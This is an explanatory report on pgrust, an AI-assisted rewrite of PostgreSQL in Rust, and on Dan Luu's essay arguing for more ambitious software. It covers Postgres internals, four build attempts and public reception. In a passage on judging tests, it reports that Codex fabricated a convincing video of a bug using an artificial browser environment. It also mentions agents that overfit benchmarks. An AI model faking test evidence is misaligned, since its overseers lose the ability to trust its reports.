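# Michael Malis's pgrust, an AI-assisted rewrite of Postgres, and Dan Luu's case for more ambitious software

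## Postgres, pgrust and the people involved

PostgreSQL, or Postgres, is a widely used open-source database. It stores data in tables, which other programs read and change by sending it queries in SQL, the standard database query language. Work on Postgres began in the 1980s, and it now has about a million lines of code in the programming language C. pgrust is a rewrite of Postgres in another language, Rust. Michael Malis and Jason Seibel have been building it since April 2026, using AI models to write the code.

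In October 2026, the programmer and essayist Dan Luu used pgrust as his first example of software that was once too large for a few people to attempt but no longer is. To judge that claim, readers need some idea of what a database does and why anyone would want to replace Postgres.

### What Postgres does with a query

In *Postgres in Rust* (2026), on malisper.me, Malis describes how Postgres runs the query `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`, which asks for the names of all users over thirty. The parser turns the text into a data structure that represents the request. The planner then chooses how to carry it out. Here it can either read the whole table and keep the rows that match, or use an index on age if one exists. A query that combines several tables can be run in many more ways, and the planner uses statistics that Postgres keeps about the data to estimate how much work each would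 take. Malis considers the planner, at 50,000 lines, the most complicated part of the system. Finally, the executor runs the plan and fetches the rows from the storage layer, which manages the tables on disk and in memory. Postgres has perhaps 15 other core subsystems.

A minimal version of this is now quick to build, and most of the difficulty is in the parts it leaves out. Malis had one running real SQL a little over three hours after he started, according to *pgrust* (2026), his first post on the project.

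One such thing is durability. A change that Postgres has confirmed must survive a power cut, even one halfway through the next operation. Another is concurrency. Many queries read and change the same rows at once, and each needs a consistent view of them. Concurrency bugs depend on timing, so they are intermittent. In an early version of pgrust, an extra row would sometimes appear, and sometimes a row would never appear. Malis eventually traced this to data that could change in memory after pgrust had written it to disk, so some operations never reached the disk.

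By Malis's count, Postgres also has over 300 data types, nearly 500 SQL keywords and more than 3,000 built-in functions, and an existing application may depend on the exact behaviour of any of them.

Postgres's developers check that behaviour with a regression suite, a collection of SQL queries with the expected output for each. They run it after changing the code, and a difference in output suggests that the change broke something. Malis put its size at 50,000 queries in April; an early pgrust README gives more than 46,000. Someone rewriting the database can also use the suite as a list of features still to build. They can use Postgres itself as an oracle, a source of known right answers, by sending both programs the same query and comparing the results.

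### Why Rust, and what the agents do

A C program can read or write memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list or in a block it has already freed. This can cause a crash, a security hole or silently corrupted data. Rust's compiler rejects most such code before it runs. Programmers occasionally need to opt out of some of the checks, which they do by marking a piece of code `unsafe`.

Malis switched from C to Rust because he expects AI, which he says "still makes a lot of mistakes", to add features more safely to a Rust codebase. Two weeks into the project he had stopped reading most of the AI's code, so an automatic check on every line was valuable to him. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, also calls Rust a really good fit for this way of working, though as one of the language's designers he is hardly neutral. The compiler's guarantee covers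 memory errors, but a function that returns the wrong rows will still compile.

Malis built pgrust using coding agents, which are AI models that work on a codebase over many steps. Given an instruction such as "add JSON support", an agent reads the existing files, writes code, compiles it, runs the tests, looks at the failures and tries again. Malis began with OpenAI's Codex and later used Anthropic's Claude as well, eventually running more than a hundred agents at once.

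Malis meant the rewrite as a first step toward specific changes to Postgres, which he had in mind from his years of running it. *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* (2026), the announcement of the June milestone, gives the goal as making Postgres "easier to change from the inside".

### Malis, Seibel and Luu

Malis joined the analytics company Heap after finishing high school in 2015. He says in a Y Combinator profile that he worked on scaling its Postgres cluster of around a petabyte (a million gigabytes), took over the database team, and earned the nickname "Michael Margins" for the money he saved. A speaker's page at PGConf US, a Postgres conference, lists a 2019 talk he gave on drawing fractals with SQL queries. It also describes him as leader of Heap's database team and founder of Perfalytics, a tool for analysing Postgres performance. He later founded Freshpaint, which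 handles marketing data for healthcare companies, and was its CEO when it had 120 people.

He has also written dozens of posts about Postgres internals. The older ones on malisper.me go back to at least 2017 and cover topics such as the layout of table files on disk. Malis could review an agent's plan for a storage layer because he already knew how a storage layer should work, so his results with pgrust are limited evidence of how someone without that background would do.

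Seibel, a friend of Malis's, co-created pgrust. Malis credits him with getting a mechanical translator to convert all of Postgres into Rust, a step toward the current version.

Luu writes long, measurement-heavy essays on software at danluu.com. Another programmer, Jared Norman (2026), in *Hardly Promethean*, summarises one from August as arguing that AI has put specialised performance work within reach of almost anyone, and says Luu is careful about caveats, such as that agents overfit to benchmarks. Luu writes about pgrust as someone who knows Malis. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Luu (2026) says that he knows Malis well enough to trust the work unseen, that he looked into it only because he was writing about it, and that he would have assumed pgrust was junk if he hadn't known Malis. He also thanks Malis for comments on the essay, whose title is something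 Malis had been telling him since early in the year.

### Malis's four complaints about Postgres

Malis calls Postgres one of the greatest databases there are, but he says several design decisions from decades ago still cause outages at companies, especially startups with no database specialist. *The four horsemen behind thousands of Postgres outages* (Malis, 2026) describes four problem areas and what he would like pgrust to do about each.

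He considers vacuum the worst of these. When a user deletes a row, Postgres marks it as deleted but leaves it in the table, partly so that it can still undo the transaction (a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all). A background job called vacuum removes these rows later. It has to read through the data to find them, which competes with users' queries for the disk. If an administrator slows vacuum down to limit this, deleted rows may pile up faster than it removes them.

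Vacuum also protects against transaction number wraparound, which can stop the database altogether. Postgres stamps every row with the number of the transaction that wrote it, and later queries use that number to tell whether the row belongs to their past. The number has 32 bits, so the counter starts again from the bottom after about 4.3 billion transactions. Postgres therefore treats the numbers as a circle, in which the half behind the current transaction counts as the past and the half ahead as the future. This leaves a usable span of 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. Malis gives the limit as four billion, but the practical limit is the two billion given in the guides of Netdata, a monitoring company.

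Suppose transaction 100 writes a row. Without vacuum, once the transaction counter moved more than 2^31 places past 100, Postgres would treat the row as written in the future and hide it from every query, although it would still be on disk. Vacuum prevents this by "freezing" old rows, which marks them as older than everything else so that Postgres can reuse their transaction numbers. If vacuum falls too far behind, Postgres refuses new writes before any row can disappear, which for most applications is effectively an outage. At a thousand writing transactions a second, a database that never froze any rows would stop accepting writes in about 25 days.

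Malis guesses that wraparound has caused thousands or tens of thousands of outages, and he links to accounts from Sentry and Mailchimp. He is considering two remedies. The first is a 64-bit counter, which would last hundreds of millions of years at the same rate. A patch for it exists, but Postgres's maintainers have been reluctant to adopt it because it adds 32 bits to every row and breaks compatibility with earlier versions. The second is an undo log, as in Oracle's database, which marks deleted rows differently and needs no vacuum. Either remedy would probably conflict with one of pgrust's selling points, that it can start directly on the data files of an existing Postgres 18.3 installation. The October release announcement lists no change to vacuum.

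Malis next discusses how Postgres handles connections. Postgres starts a separate operating-system process for each client and turns clients away once it reaches a maximum number of connections, which an administrator can change only by restarting the database. Many companies put a connection pooler such as PgBouncer in front of Postgres to share a small number of connections among many clients, which Malis calls a partial fix. Processes are also slow to start, so Postgres splits a single query among several of them only when the query is long. Threads, which share one process and its memory, have much less overhead. People have talked for years about moving Postgres to threads, but the change would affect nearly all of the code.

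pgrust has used threads from the beginning. The usual argument for processes is isolation, since a fault in one is less likely to damage the others, and Malis writes that Rust's compile-time guarantees make this "isn't a risk" for pgrust. That goes too far. The guarantees deal with one thread corrupting another's memory, but a single process that runs out of memory can still go down with every connection in it. Malis (2026), in *pgrust v0.4-beta*, in fact warns that pgrust may refuse some large analytical queries in order to avoid exactly that.

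The complaint about query plans is that the planner's mistakes can make a query that should take 10 milliseconds take 10 minutes. At a previous company, Malis's team had to turn off nested loop joins for the entire database. A nested loop join goes through the rows of one table and looks up the matches for each in another. This is fast for ten rows but very slow if the planner expected ten and there are a million. Turning off these joins everywhere also slows the queries they suited, but in May Malis saw no finer way to control them. MySQL, by contrast, accepts hints for individual queries.

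This complaint is weaker now. On November 19, the PostgreSQL Global Development Group announced an extension that lets users control the planner's decisions (*PostgreSQL 19 Released!*, 2026), and its *Release Notes* (2026) describe a companion that applies planning advice automatically, depending on the query. The same release can reclaim the disk space that deleted rows leave behind in a table without blocking reads and writes, but this doesn't address the 32-bit counter. Malis wants to go further and build a planner that detects when a familiar query has suddenly become slow and corrects its own plan. In May he described that as one of the more theoretical parts of pgrust.

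His last complaint is about JSON, which Heap stored a lot of and which he blames for most of the trouble with nested loops. JSON is a text format for data without a fixed set of columns, and Postgres can store it in a binary form, JSONB. Postgres keeps no detailed statistics on what is inside JSONB, so the planner has to guess how many rows will match a query. An older message to a Postgres mailing list, *working around JSONB's lack of stats?*, gives the guess as a flat 1%. In a table of a million documents, the planner would estimate that 10,000 carry the tags "math" and "physics", whether the true number was 3 or 500,000. The October version of pgrust collects statistics on JSONB.

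Malis makes two other complaints in his posts. Postgres has more than 350 settings, and one wrong value can cause an outage. Its design also dates from a time when waiting for the disk made databases slow. In *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics*, Malis (2026) argues that the processor and memory now matter more, because many datasets fit in memory and disks have become hundreds of times faster. His complaint about this outdated design has shaped the later releases of pgrust more than his complaint about vacuum has.

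### Timeline

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Malis publishes his first post two weeks into the project, with 250,000 lines of Rust and a third of the regression tests passing |
| May 7 | The "four horsemen" post |
| June | A new version passes all the regression tests; the older public code goes into an archive dated June 23 |
| Late July | Version 0.2, mostly about speed |
| Between late July and October 22 | Version 0.3, mostly bug fixes and compatibility with Postgres |
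| October 22 | Version 0.4-beta, with a new query engine and JSONB statistics; Malis still advises against using pgrust as the primary database for data one cannot afford to lose |
| October | Luu's essay |

At the start of December, the pgrust page on malisper.me listed no later release. Its newest entry was *Programming at Light Speed* (2026), Malis's October 29 account of how the new query engine works. Since October 22, though, Malis and Seibel have put each change into the public repository as soon as it is ready, so releases are now a less reliable guide to the state of the code. Postgres 18.3, the version pgrust set out to match, came out on February 26, and version 19 has since succeeded it.

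## What Dan Luu argues from pgrust

pgrust takes up only the first few paragraphs of Luu's essay. He draws a general claim from it about what programmers can now build, and then turns mostly to projects of his own. Put in order, the argument Luu makes from pgrust goes roughly like this:

1. Most AI-generated rewrites of existing software are bad. Nobody has time to look into all of them, so it is reasonable to assume that an unfamiliar one is bad too.
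2. pgrust is an exception. Luu knows Malis's work and trusts it, and Malis's testing has been thorough enough to find bugs in Postgres itself.
3. Bad projects make life harder for people choosing software, but they don't limit what a careful person can build.
4. So people can now build things that used to be too large to be feasible. If they do "a reasonable job with testing and benchmarking", the result can be good enough to use.

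Much of Luu's argument depends on the difference between choosing software and building it. Someone choosing a database mostly sees other people's claims about it, and Luu thinks most such claims are misleading. A builder knows how much testing they have done, so the failure rate of careless projects is weak evidence about their own chances. This assumes that most rewrites fail because of carelessness. If agents couldn't handle something as complicated as a database, a careful builder would fail too. Luu offers pgrust as evidence that they can.

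Luu's idea of reasonable testing is demanding by most programmers' standards. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes the practices of Centaur, the chip company where he spent the first decade of his career. Centaur had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers, with about 1,000 machines generating and running tests at all times. Engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and didn't review each other's code by default. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and he estimates that 55% of its effort went into testing. This background helps explain why a million lines of unreviewed code bother him less than most people.

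### Reception on Hacker News

Luu writes that whenever he sees pgrust on a news aggregator, most people dismiss it as "vibeslop". Two threads on Hacker News, a site where programmers discuss links, were more mixed, but we can't infer from individual comments how common each view is.

In the July thread, Malis said pgrust was not in production use. One commenter asked him whether he knew what he was doing. He replied by pointing to his years of running a large Postgres cluster, his posts and his talks, one of them on writing a Lisp interpreter in SQL. Another found his claim of a 50% speedup on transactions suspicious and asked whether he had left fsync on. This setting makes Postgres wait until its data has reached the disk, and turning it off is an easy way to look fast. A third objected to AI-built rewrites in general, because they are usually the work of one person who hasn't put in enough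 time to show they will stick with it, and because contributors have to pay for AI to take part. But someone else wished the whole front page were "stuff like this".

The harshest comment appeared on Hacker News in August, after the release of version 0.2. The commenter had found two commits, or saved sets of changes, in pgrust's public repository. The first contained 1.5 million lines and had the message "hey claude, do a breakthrough". The second was labelled "blog post". The commenter described the project as "one person cosplaying a serious engineering team" and said that its bus factor, the number of people whose loss would end the project, was one.

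Another commenter replied that the second commit's message also included the location of the actual history, almost 6,000 commits under the v0.2 release tag. The odd wording of the first message was a joke about a prompt someone had used to find a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture.

So pgrust was not the output of a single Claude session. But the history under the tag begins on July 2, so it omits the project's first months, and few outsiders will read 6,000 commits. The complaint about the bus factor doesn't account for Seibel, though a project that depends on two people isn't much safer. The later work is easier to follow because Malis now develops pgrust in the open.

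Other August comments were mainly about maintenance and licensing rather than code quality. One commenter predicted that people would still choose Postgres in five or ten years because they trust its team to keep maintaining it. Several objected to pgrust's licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to offer its users the source code. They said many companies ban the licence. Malis answered that it stops Amazon from repackaging and selling pgrust, and offered a commercial licence to anyone who needs one.

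Another commenter pointed out that a cloud provider could now make its own port, since pgrust had shown how little one costs. If so, the code is worth less than it looks, and pgrust's value to a company would come more from its testing and upkeep.

### Judging a project too large to read

One July commenter usually judges a project by looking through its commits, but could not do that with pgrust because it had 7,101 commits made in less than a month. Reading the code is no easier, since 1.5 million lines would take about a year and a half at 500 lines an hour, 40 hours a week.

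Luu relies on reputation instead. In August, he wrote in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that he would trust pgrust's benchmarks without having looked into the details, because Malis started the project. He generally assumes other people's performance claims are false in spirit unless he has a reason to believe them. He admits this rule will sometimes be wrong, but he doesn't know what else to do when someone can generate in seconds what takes others minutes or hours to understand. He has tried asking AI models to assess such claims and found their answers "often quite wrong".

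The rule may work for Luu, but readers who have never met Malis can't apply it. They learn only that Luu vouches for him, which helps if they already trust Luu. Malis's record is also mostly in running and explaining Postgres, which is weaker evidence of how well he can supervise a hundred agents writing code that he mostly doesn't read.

By late October, Milovidov had challenged the benchmarks that Luu was willing to take on trust. His *Remove pgrust* proposed deleting pgrust's results from ClickBench, a public benchmark for analytical databases, and accused the project of cheating by caching results and using code specific to the benchmark's 43 queries. Milovidov works on ClickHouse, the database that pgrust says it beats, so he is hardly neutral. But Malis's reputation can't settle the accusation, which is about what the code does.

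The bugs in Postgres are better evidence for someone who doesn't know Malis, because the reports are on a public mailing list where anyone can check them. They suggest that a lot of serious testing has taken place, as Luu says, but they don't show how many bugs remain in pgrust. In August Malis said that his proofs and comparisons with Postgres had covered only about 15% of what needed checking.

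Some commenters on Hacker News discussed how to judge a project like this. One expected reviewers to examine the testing process instead of each commit. Another was sceptical of rewrites that rely on an existing test suite, because no suite for a program as complex as Postgres covers everything that matters. A third would have people focus on the parts that could lose data and leave the rest to the agents. The most practical suggestion, and I'd say the only one that doesn't require trusting the developers, was to copy the queries from a busy production database to both Postgres and pgrust, then compare the answers and eventually the tables.

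Anyone who reviews the tests instead of the code also has to check that the tests run the real program, because agents can fake test results. Luu once asked Codex to find the commit that had broken a feature. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before that commit and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had made the video in an artificial browser environment designed to show the failure.

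### How much one success can show

Luu came across pgrust because he knows Malis, and he wrote about it because it looked good, so he could have written the same essay whether 10 or 500 out of 1,000 careful attempts at a rewrite on this scale had succeeded. One success shows that such a rewrite is possible, but a programmer deciding whether to spend a year on one would also want to know the odds. The essay's other examples don't help much in estimating them, since they are projects that Luu or people he knows chose to talk about.

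Whether pgrust already counts as a success depends on what "good enough to use" means. Luu's standard for his own tools is "works for me". He spent a few hours of his own time getting a set of projects to that standard, which he thinks would once have taken him a year or more. He says turning any of them into a useful product would take a lot more work, and he thinks AI would speed up that work by a smaller factor.

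The gap between the two standards is especially wide for a database. If a personal search tool crashes, its owner can go back to the old one. A database that silently drops one order in a million may run for months before anyone notices, and by then the backups are missing the same orders. In August, when someone asked about using pgrust as a live copy of a production database for analytics, Malis told them to try it only for something non-critical and to expect issues. He gave a similar warning with the October beta. So pgrust is good evidence that two people with AI can build a Postgres replacement that others can run and test, but it is not yet a finished one.

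### Why Luu denies that everything "just works"

Luu disagrees with people who say that the newest models have solved software. Newer models can complete more tasks from a single request, but he responds by taking on harder projects, where they still struggle. He finds that he gets farther from "it just works" with each new model. He thinks this is because models have improved faster at building things than at checking them without a lot of help.

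His experiments support part of this. When Luu asked agents to use particular testing techniques, they mostly did so superficially, for example by proving things that had little to do with the likely bugs. After the essay, Luu reported in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that a newer OpenAI model seemed to use the techniques more effectively. It still never fully passed his tests for a reimplementation of Pandoc, a large program that converts between document formats.

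Checking has therefore improved too, and these experiments don't measure whether it is falling further behind. Luu bases that claim on his experience, but someone who keeps moving on to harder projects might get the same impression even if the gap weren't growing.

If Luu is right about the gap, his own advice is harder to follow. He says large projects are feasible for people who test them reasonably well, but testing is also where the models need the most help, and they need more of it as a project grows. Malis knew Postgres and could check his rewrite against it as an oracle, but someone building an entirely new kind of database would have no such oracle.

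### "Can" and "should"

Malis said in casual conversation that we "should" be more ambitious. Luu says he would have written "we can be more ambitious" instead, and that Malis might have too if he had been writing a post. Luu asks readers not to make too much of the difference, and ends the essay by repeating Malis's version.

A single good example could show that people can build ambitious software, but to show that they should, Luu would also have to compare the likely benefits with the costs and with other uses of the same effort. Malis says he is putting hundreds of thousands of dollars into pgrust. That money could have paid for work on Postgres itself, where improvements reach existing users without their having to switch databases. On the other hand, Malis may get some of the deeper changes he wants, such as the move to threads, sooner on his own.

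Ambitious projects can also burden people who didn't write them. Users may lose data, somebody has to maintain the software after its developers lose interest, and strangers spend time working out whether a project is any good. Luu thinks that software seems to be getting worse even though good testing has become easier, so there is little reason to expect that everyone who follows his call for ambition will also adopt his testing habits.

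Luu gives one reason that bears on "should", which is that even if pgrust never succeeds, the attempt will have improved Postgres in a lasting way through the bugs Malis reported. That is a real benefit, and the rewrite contributed to it, because comparing two implementations can expose wrong answers that don't cause a crash. But people can also look for bugs in Postgres without rewriting it, and Luu doesn't estimate how many of these bugs they would have found that way, or at what cost.

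## How pgrust was built: four attempts

Malis and Seibel abandoned three versions of pgrust before a fourth passed all of Postgres's regression tests in June 2026. Most of what outsiders know about these attempts comes from a post Malis published on malisper.me in July. He meant it as a guide for people who want to rewrite old systems, and more than half of it is about what went wrong. His April posts cover the first version in more detail, and he wrote them before he knew it would fail.

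| Version | Method | Lines of Rust | Outcome | Cost, by Malis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pgrust-og | A new database, one feature at a time | 450,000 in its third week | 96% of the tests, then stuck on the planner | $1,600 |
| c2rust version | Automatic translation of all the C code | 5.3 million | 100% of the tests, but almost impossible to clean up | No figure |
| pgrust-idiomatic | Agents rewrite the translated code piece by piece | No figure | The pieces didn't fit together | $50,000 |
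| pgrust-fabled | The same, with the connections between pieces checked early | 1.8 million | 100% of the tests, but about 8 times slower than Postgres | $50,000 |

### pgrust-og: one feature at a time

Malis started a new database instead of replacing the C code inside Postgres with Rust one component at a time. He thought the components depended on each other too heavily to be replaced individually, and he wanted something that ran at every stage.

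On the first day Malis needed four parts: storage, a parser, concurrency control and an executor. According to his first post on malisper.me, he pointed Codex at the Postgres source code for each part, asked it to explain how the code worked, and then built a minimal Rust version with it. By the end of the day pgrust could create tables, join them, change rows and roll back transactions. He spent much of the first week debugging. He asked Codex to find the cause of each bug and write a small program that reproduced it. If Codex couldn't, he reran the failing test until he could trigger the bug reliably, and by then the cause was usually easier to see.

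In the second week he turned to the regression suite. Codex could often get half of the tests for a large feature passing in one go, but some small features took much longer. Support for comments on tables took Codex longer than most of JSON support, because it meant changing existing code, while JSON was mostly new code.

Codex typically worked for five minutes at a time while Malis waited, so on April 13 he installed Conductor, a program for running several agents at once. It gives each agent a separate copy of the code, called a git worktree, so agents don't overwrite each other's files. At first he gave each agent a whole feature, such as views or date functions. The agents wrote tens of thousands of lines in two or three hours, but he needed another two hours to merge the copies because each agent had also changed the parser, the planner and the executor.

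The next day he gave the agents small slices of features instead. An agent would get a few more tests to pass, merge its work into the main copy and continue from there. This kept the copies from drifting apart, and Malis got up to 17 agents before his laptop ran out of processing power.

But the agents ran only some of the tests before merging, so the main copy of the code kept breaking, and other agents often needed a couple of hours at the end of the day to repair it. As malisper.me's *pgrust update at 67 postgres compatibility and accelerating* explains, Malis then set up a merge queue, which checks every change and admits only those that pass.

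He compares his role at this stage to designing a factory. Compiling the parser took about half of pgrust's build time. He cut the time to rebuild everything else from about 60 seconds to 36 by moving part of the parser into its own unit. The agents rebuilt pgrust constantly, so this freed enough processing power to run more of them. They also filled over 100 gigabytes of disk with duplicate build files until he made them share one directory. By then the agents spent more time waiting for builds and tests than for the AI model, so he gave up Codex's fast mode, which cost twice as much, and ran more agents at normal speed.

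By late April pgrust-og had 450,000 lines and passed two thirds of the tests. Malis had eight Codex subscriptions at $200 a month, because each one stopped working when it hit its five-hour or weekly limit. In two weeks he had merged 280 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes. On one day the agents added 90,000 lines and raised the share of passing tests from 57% to 67%. He had expected progress to slow, but each additional test was taking fewer tokens to pass (tokens are the small chunks of text used to measure AI use). He saw no specific reason why pgrust couldn't pass close to 100% of the tests that week.

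It took about four weeks in all to reach 96%, and then the planner tests stopped him. Malis illustrates the problem with the query from the start of this report, `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`. In simplified notation, these are the plans that the two databases produced:

```
Postgres:   SeqScan(table 1, filter: age > 30, output: name)

pgrust-og:  Projection(name)
              Filter(age > 30)
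                SeqScan("users")
```

Postgres has one node, a sequential scan, which reads the table from start to end and stores the condition and the output column as fields. pgrust-og had separate nodes for reading the table, applying the condition and returning the output column. It also referred to the table by name, while Postgres uses the table's number within the query.

Different query plans can return the right rows, but Malis ran into trouble when he tried to make pgrust-og choose the same plans as Postgres. Many Postgres functions take a scan node and find the filter inside it. The equivalent function in pgrust-og might need the scan, the filter or the projection, depending on where it was called from. To fix this one difference, agents would have had to rewrite all the code that used any of the three, and Malis found dozens of differences like it. He calls the result an "organ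 transplant failure". These differences made him suspect others in areas such as replication and backups, and he concluded that he could never get pgrust-og ready for production.

His April forecast was wrong because most of the earlier tests had needed only a missing function or a small change, while the last few percent depended on design decisions made in the first days. Some of Postgres's tests also print the query plan, so a database can return correct rows and still fail them. The stall is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to match Postgres exactly than of whether agents can build a working database.

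The $1,600 is eight subscriptions for one month. It doesn't include anything for Malis's time.

### The c2rust version: automatic translation

For the next attempt, Malis and Seibel wanted Rust code that matched Postgres line by line, so they could check one against the other. They used c2rust, an open-source program that translates C into Rust by fixed rules, without AI.

After two days of work, Seibel had c2rust translating all of Postgres into 5.3 million lines of unsafe Rust, about five times the length of the original. Much of the growth is probably because c2rust works on C code after abbreviations have been expanded and shared definitions copied into each file. The translation passed the full regression suite and ran at about the speed of Postgres. It also kept Postgres's binary interface, the low-level conventions that compiled programs use to call each other, so existing Postgres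 extensions could in principle work with it, which Malis hadn't thought possible.

If the goal had been only to have Postgres in Rust, they could have stopped there. But Malis wanted Rust for the compiler's checks, and almost none of the memory checks applied to this code. His example is `makeAlias`, a short function that records the alternative name a query gives to a table, such as `u` in `FROM users u`. The c2rust version receives two raw pointers, which are bare memory addresses. One leads to the text of the name and the other to a list of column names. The function reserves memory for a new record, copies the name into it, stores the address of the list and returns the address of the record. Rust's compiler can't tell whether any of these addresses still leads to valid data, so the function has to be marked `unsafe`. A Rust programmer would more likely write something like this:

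```rust
fn make_alias(name: &str, columns: Vec<String>) -> Alias {
    Alias { name: name.to_string(), columns }
}
```

Here the new record owns its list of columns, and the compiler ensures that nothing else frees or changes that list. These three lines are easy to write, but every function that calls `makeAlias` still passes it raw addresses and is written to receive one back. Each caller has to change, and so does the code that supplies its list. The functions that `makeAlias` calls may have to change too. Malis writes that converting one function could mean changing hundreds, and that a single conversion took hours.

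He and Seibel looked for ways to do this gradually. They considered keeping a safe and an unsafe version of every function, or making the inside of each package safe while leaving its outward-facing functions unsafe. Neither approach worked well.

### pgrust-idiomatic: one crate at a time

c2rust produced about 1,000 crates, the units in which Rust code is compiled, roughly one for each C file. Malis decided to leave them unchanged and start an empty codebase, where agents would rewrite the crates one by one in the idiomatic style of an experienced Rust programmer. He had earlier rejected a similar plan for the C files because nothing would work until every file was done. He changed his mind after Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust file by file.

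Malis first led Codex through a few crates himself, mostly telling it to get rid of `unsafe`. Then he had it write his feedback into three skills, which are files of instructions that an agent follows for a particular kind of task:

- `find-next-crate` looks for a crate that nobody has ported yet and that depends only on crates that are finished.
- `port-crate` rewrites that crate in idiomatic Rust.
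- `audit-crate` compares the result with both the c2rust version and the original C, and reports any problems. Malis then looked into these himself.

This went well until the agents reached Postgres's code for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. Malis asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rewrite all 228 functions, which took up about 16,000 lines of translated code. After five minutes and 185,000 tokens, the model stopped and reported that it had done 11 functions. He told it to keep going until it finished, and 334,000 tokens later it again reported 11. He spent about two days trying other methods, such as rewriting one function at a time or having a cheap model write a draft for an expensive one to clean up.

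Anthropic then released dynamic workflows, a feature that lets Claude divide a task among many subagents in a structured way. Claude gave each of the four regular-expression files to a different subagent, had other subagents review and fix the results, and had one more combine them. After 30 minutes, the combined code contained all 228 functions.

Malis credits the workflow. That is plausible, since each subagent handled only one file, but he had also switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude, and a single Claude agent might have done better too. He checked the result by looking through the code and asking Claude how many functions it contained. This is reasonable evidence that Claude hadn't skipped anything, but much weaker evidence that the functions were correct, and the rest of the database didn't exist yet.

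He used workflows for everything from then on. He ran three to six at a time, often with more than 100 subagents in total, although he gives the number as up to 40 in the same post's summary. They used up a subscription's five-hour allowance in minutes, so he accepted a much larger bill and decided that a finished pgrust would be worth any amount under $100,000. He reasoned that Postgres had probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That comparison is too favorable to pgrust, because someone porting Postgres gets the results of that spending for free.

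Workflows also wasted time, because every subagent had to finish one stage before any could start the next. Malis eventually replaced the workflows with a central agent that started work on a new crate whenever a subagent became free.

#### Seams

A difference between C and Rust ended pgrust-idiomatic. Two C files can call each other's functions, but two Rust crates can't depend on each other, directly or through other crates. Postgres is full of these circular dependencies. In Malis's example, the executor calls the storage code to read data, and the storage code calls back to the executor to report progress.

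The agents broke these circles with what Claude called "seams". The storage crate declares an empty slot for a function, and its code calls whatever is in the slot. When pgrust starts, it puts the executor's function in the slot. The storage crate never has to refer to the executor, so the dependency runs in only one direction.

A seam works only if the slot and the function agree about types, that is, about what kind of data passes between them. The following simplified example has a mismatch:

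```rust
// In the storage crate: a slot for a function that takes a number
pub static REPORT: OnceLock<fn(usize)> = OnceLock::new();

// In the executor crate: a function that takes a table description
pub fn report_progress(table: &RelationData) { /* ... */ }

// At startup: the compiler rejects this line
storage::REPORT.set(executor::report_progress);
```

Each crate compiles without the last line, and the error appears only when someone adds it. In pgrust-idiomatic, that step came at the end, after all the code compiled and seemed to be ported. Malis told Claude to connect the seams, but Claude couldn't. When he investigated, he found around ten thousand seams that didn't match their functions.

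His example is `Relation`, Postgres's name for a pointer to the description of a table. The natural equivalent in Rust is a reference, `&RelationData`. Claude Opus, the Anthropic model doing much of the work, had used a reference in some places, a plain number in others, and elsewhere an object identifier, the number under which Postgres lists a table in its catalogue. Malis doesn't know why. It may have contributed that many subagents were making the choice separately, with nothing forcing them to agree.

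These mismatches are hard to repair one at a time. A function that receives a number has to look up the table before using it, and code that uses numbers may have no table description to pass on. To fix a single mismatch, Malis had to remove one of the wrong definitions everywhere it occurred, which was as hard as cleaning up the c2rust code. He tried for several days without success, and Claude Fable, a newly released and stronger model, couldn't fix the code either.

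Malis had run into a smaller version of this problem in April, when agents that worked separately for a few hours produced code that took two hours to merge. Frequent merging solved it then, but it couldn't reveal the problem in pgrust-idiomatic, where code with a bad seam could merge without conflict and caused no error until someone connected the seam.

### pgrust-fabled: checking the seams early

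Malis started again in June and gave Fable the code of all the earlier versions and his notes on the problems in each. The work still went crate by crate, but `find-next-crate` now prioritized crates that would fill open seams, and the audits now looked for seams that didn't match. Agents would therefore find a mismatch while little other code depended on it.

Fable wrote little of this version, despite its name. Anthropic shut off access to the model after about 50,000 lines, and Malis continued with Opus. He ran regular audits, made sure the seams stayed connected and fixed problems as they came up. After the agents had ported everything, the remaining seams still had to be connected and bugs fixed before pgrust passed the whole regression suite.

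Opus had also written the parts of pgrust-idiomatic that didn't fit together, and Malis gives the same cost for both versions. The earlier checks therefore probably made the difference, rather than a better model or more money. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the agents could now consult the failed version and Malis had more practice.

The code was about eight times slower than Postgres, which Malis blames on trying to write the most idiomatic Rust possible. The c2rust translation had been about as fast as Postgres, so Rust itself wasn't the cause.

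In July Malis was working on a fifth version, pgrust-fast, which he says Fable wrote completely. He had spent $200,000 on it so far, bringing the total to about $300,000. It was probably the basis of version 0.2, released at the end of that month, so people who try pgrust now are probably not running the code from the four attempts.

#### Conflicting figures

Malis puts the June code at 1.8 million lines. In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, Ruohang Feng, founder of the Postgres distribution Pigsty, counted 2.4 million lines of Rust in 1,464 crates. Neither man explains how he counted, but the gap could arise if only one count included blank lines and comments. The 1.5 million lines that a Hacker News commenter objected to in August were in version 0.2, not the June code.

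Feng also counted 7,103 commits between June 12 and June 24, of which 6,264 are under Malis's name, 832 under Claude Fable 5's and seven under Seibel's. Feng names Fable as the model behind the port, but Malis, who is in a better position to know, puts its contribution at 50,000 lines, less than 3% of the code. The name on a commit depends on how someone has set up the software. Agents must have made most of the commits under Malis's name, since 6,264 in 13 days is one every three minutes, day and night. Seibel's seven commits are also a poor measure of his contribution, since he got the c2rust translation to work.

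Malis's own cost figures are also inconsistent. He first gives the cost of pgrust-idiomatic as $50,000, but at the end of his post he says he put $100,000 into it. The larger number matches the total for all four attempts, so he was probably using the name to cover all of them.

### What Malis read, and what outsiders can check

Malis read less and less of the code as the project grew. In July he wrote that, for the core parts of pgrust-og, he had reviewed Codex's plans, sent back corrections and read the code thoroughly. But in April he had written that he "never actually looked at the code" for the storage layer, parser, concurrency controls and executor. He may have meant Postgres's C code in April and the new Rust code in July, but this isn't clear from either post.

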